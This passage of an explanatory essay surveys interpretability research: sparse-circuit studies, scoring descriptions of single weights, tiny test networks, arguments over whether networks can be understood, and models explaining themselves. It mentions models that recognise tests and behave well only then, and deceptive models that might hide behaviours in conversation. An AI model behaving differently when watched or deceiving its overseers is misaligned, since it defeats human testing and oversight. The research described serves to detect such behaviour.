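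Gao and colleagues tried both, and the model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also got long lists wrong. Nobody had calculated the network's output for these inputs beforehand, but the researchers could predict which way it would change, just as a scientist can predict that heating a sealed gas will raise its pressure. They also used their knowledge of the mechanism to choose which inputs to try.

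The researchers studied only three tasks this closely. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The same parts of the network may also do other jobs. The quotation circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the quotation task uses only nine of them. The bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections, and smaller components that the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

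### Beyond hand-picked circuits

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many single weights have a short description that holds for all the text a model handles. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote 100 short programs to pick out those places. For one weight, the places clustered around words such as "called" and "shouted".

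To score a program, the researchers switched the weight back on only in the places the program picked out. A program passed if this restored at least 75% of the weight's effect and switching the weight on only in the other places restored at most 25%. It also had to pick out no more than half of all places, because a program that picked out everything would restore the whole effect without describing anything. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose best program passed.

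| Model | On the text used to write the program | On new text | Reliably, over ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and the advantage grows as the test becomes stricter. But even in the best model, 85% of the sampled weights have no reliable description. A successful description also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases. Sparse transformers have tens of thousands of nonzero weights, so even the successful descriptions could run to thousands of lines. A person would still need a much shorter account of how the weights work together.

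Making a network smaller doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for researchers trying to understand networks fully. According to 4o4-ai's summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest one the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has only 32 parameters. A patient person with a calculator could step through a considerably larger network without understanding it. *AlgZoo* argues that researchers probably have to find networks with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand one with billions.

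Many predictions need much less than full understanding. Gao and colleagues predicted the bracket mistakes without knowing what most of the network does. But their method relies on sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that convert the numbers inside one model into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest using this approach for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception.

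It is unclear whether such behaviours have circuits that people can follow. When Leo Gao announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum in 2025, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale. He presumed that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

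### Situations that testers cannot build

People can test a large model without understanding any of its circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls such tests fast, inexpensive and useful for choosing which behaviours to investigate more closely. But it notes that good results on a finite set of tests do not establish which mechanism produced them.

This limitation is more serious for a large AI system than for the loan model. A lender can enter any possible applicant into the loan model and see what it does. An AI agent working in a company's computer systems for weeks will face situations that depend on other people, other programs and its own earlier actions. Testers can't construct some of these situations at all. For example, they can't realistically test how an agent would behave after breaking the encryption that protects most bank transfers,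 because nobody knows how to break it.

AI developers and outside evaluators also reported in 2026 that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves elsewhere. Testers can make the tests more realistic, but they then have to keep fooling a model that may be getting better at recognising them.

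Understanding a network's mechanism could help researchers decide what to change before they run it. For example, they might find the part that distinguishes tests from real use, switch it off and run the tests again. They would have to be sure that they had found the right part and that switching it off changed nothing else important.

### Is there always a shorter description?

All of this assumes that people can understand the mechanisms that matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption explanatory optimism and treat it as a conjecture. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to an AI system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as written notes. Its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on what they call alien concepts, which affect a network's behaviour but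 that nobody could translate into terms people understand.

They offer no argument that the conjecture is true and invite others to prove or refute it. They compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps, in the same way, any mind that can explain things can understand any other mind of a similar kind. But a slow computer imitates a fast one by carrying out every step, which would take a person 320 years for each word, so the comparison doesn't show that a faster method exists.

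The conjecture is also hard to test as it stands. It covers only systems within "some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for future work to define. If people failed to understand a network, a defender could always say that the network was outside that class.

The weak form could be true and still leave out the cases that matter most. A commenter raised this problem under Barnett's post, which discusses tree regularization, asking what people should do if something went wrong in a case where the network and its small tree disagree.

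Sceptics of interpretability doubt that anyone can predict systems as complicated as advanced AI more quickly than by running them. They point to cellular automata, grids in which each cell changes according to simple rules about its neighbours. In some of these, changing one cell at the start can transform everything that follows, and nobody knows a quicker way to find a later state than to compute all the earlier ones. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, so even complete knowledge of its weights would not be enough to predict it.

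They also argue that studying a system's internals yields little predictive information for the effort it takes, and give an example from biology. Evolution favoured animals that left many descendants, but it did so through a drive to mate, which people can satisfy without having children by using birth control. Biologists worked out this difference between the drive and what evolution selected for almost entirely from behaviour, and they still understand little about how genes produce the drive. If an AI system's goals are similarly spread across its weights, researchers might learn more from a simple theory of its behaviour than from years of work on its circuits.

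The same example shows why observing behaviour may not be enough. Before birth control, a drive to mate and a drive to leave descendants would have led to much the same behaviour, so an observer would have struggled to tell them apart. Safety researchers want to find such differences before a system reaches a situation that reveals them.

Others reply that the argument about complexity would also rule out predicting people, whose brains are extremely complicated. Yet people make useful predictions about one another from their goals, habits and knowledge. Similarly, a chess player can't predict AlphaZero's next move, but can confidently predict that it will win. Such predictions leave out almost everything that happens during the run, but they are often what people need. Chemists can often rely on predictions like these in new circumstances, while ecologists usually can't, and it is too early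 to know which field the study of neural networks will resemble. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers who study networks have an advantage over biologists because they can measure every part exactly and repeat any experiment.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a language model's beliefs from its answers to questions about probabilities, then used those beliefs to predict its decisions in other questions. It also did the reverse, using the model's decisions to predict its answers about probabilities. The method worked much better for more capable models. Less capable models became even harder to predict on subjects or kinds of question that the method had not been fitted to. More capable models may therefore be easier to predict in terms of beliefs, even though their calculations are longer. However, a statistical program made these predictions, so the study doesn't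 show that people could make them.

The sceptics are probably right that no short description will give a large language model's exact outputs. But a particular question about the model may still have a short answer, as the bracket circuit shows on a small scale. Nobody has yet shown, for a leading model, that this is true of the behaviours people most need to predict, such as whether the model will deceive its users.

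### Having the model teach its users

If people lack the concepts to understand a model, the model might be able to teach them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes this approach. A language model would hold a long conversation with a user, keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and take the initiative in explaining. The user should gradually become better at understanding the model.

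The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas could learn only from its solutions. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. It might detect that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with long-term positional play, and then choose puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. They also describe work that adds new words to a language model's vocabulary, such as one for what the model treats as a "good" answer, which can differ from what people mean by "good". If this worked widely, fewer of a model's concepts would remain unfamiliar to people.

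The method depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues concede that a conversation may miss important behaviours of a deceptive or misaligned model, and that examining the network directly may be better when the stakes are high. They suggest combining the two in "open-model surgery", in which researchers would change parts of the network while asking the model to explain the effects, much as surgeons talk to awake patients during brain operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. This could expose some lies, but only if the researchers understood the internal evidence well enough to recognise a contradiction.

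Even an honest model may predict its own behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with predictions made without consulting the model. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, in each of many academic subjects. Ranking the subjects by the average rate for other models correlated only modestly (0.37) with the model's real ranking, but this kind of prediction still did better than asking the model about itself, even in the most generous way the researchers found.

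*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models explain their own answers slightly better than other models do. It covered explanations of single answers, while *Strangers to Themselves* covered general tendencies, which are closer to what a user would want to learn from a long conversation.

Kim and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, and the method would be hard to evaluate because the user's replies shape the explanation. Two users may have completely different conversations, and researchers can't easily repeat either one. Kim and colleagues suggest letting language models play the user where appropriate, but such models don't share people's limits. A better test would have people talk to a model and then predict its behaviour in new situations. A comparison group could have similar conversations with a different model, then predict the first model's behaviour. If both groups predicted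 equally well, the first group would have learned only about language models in general.
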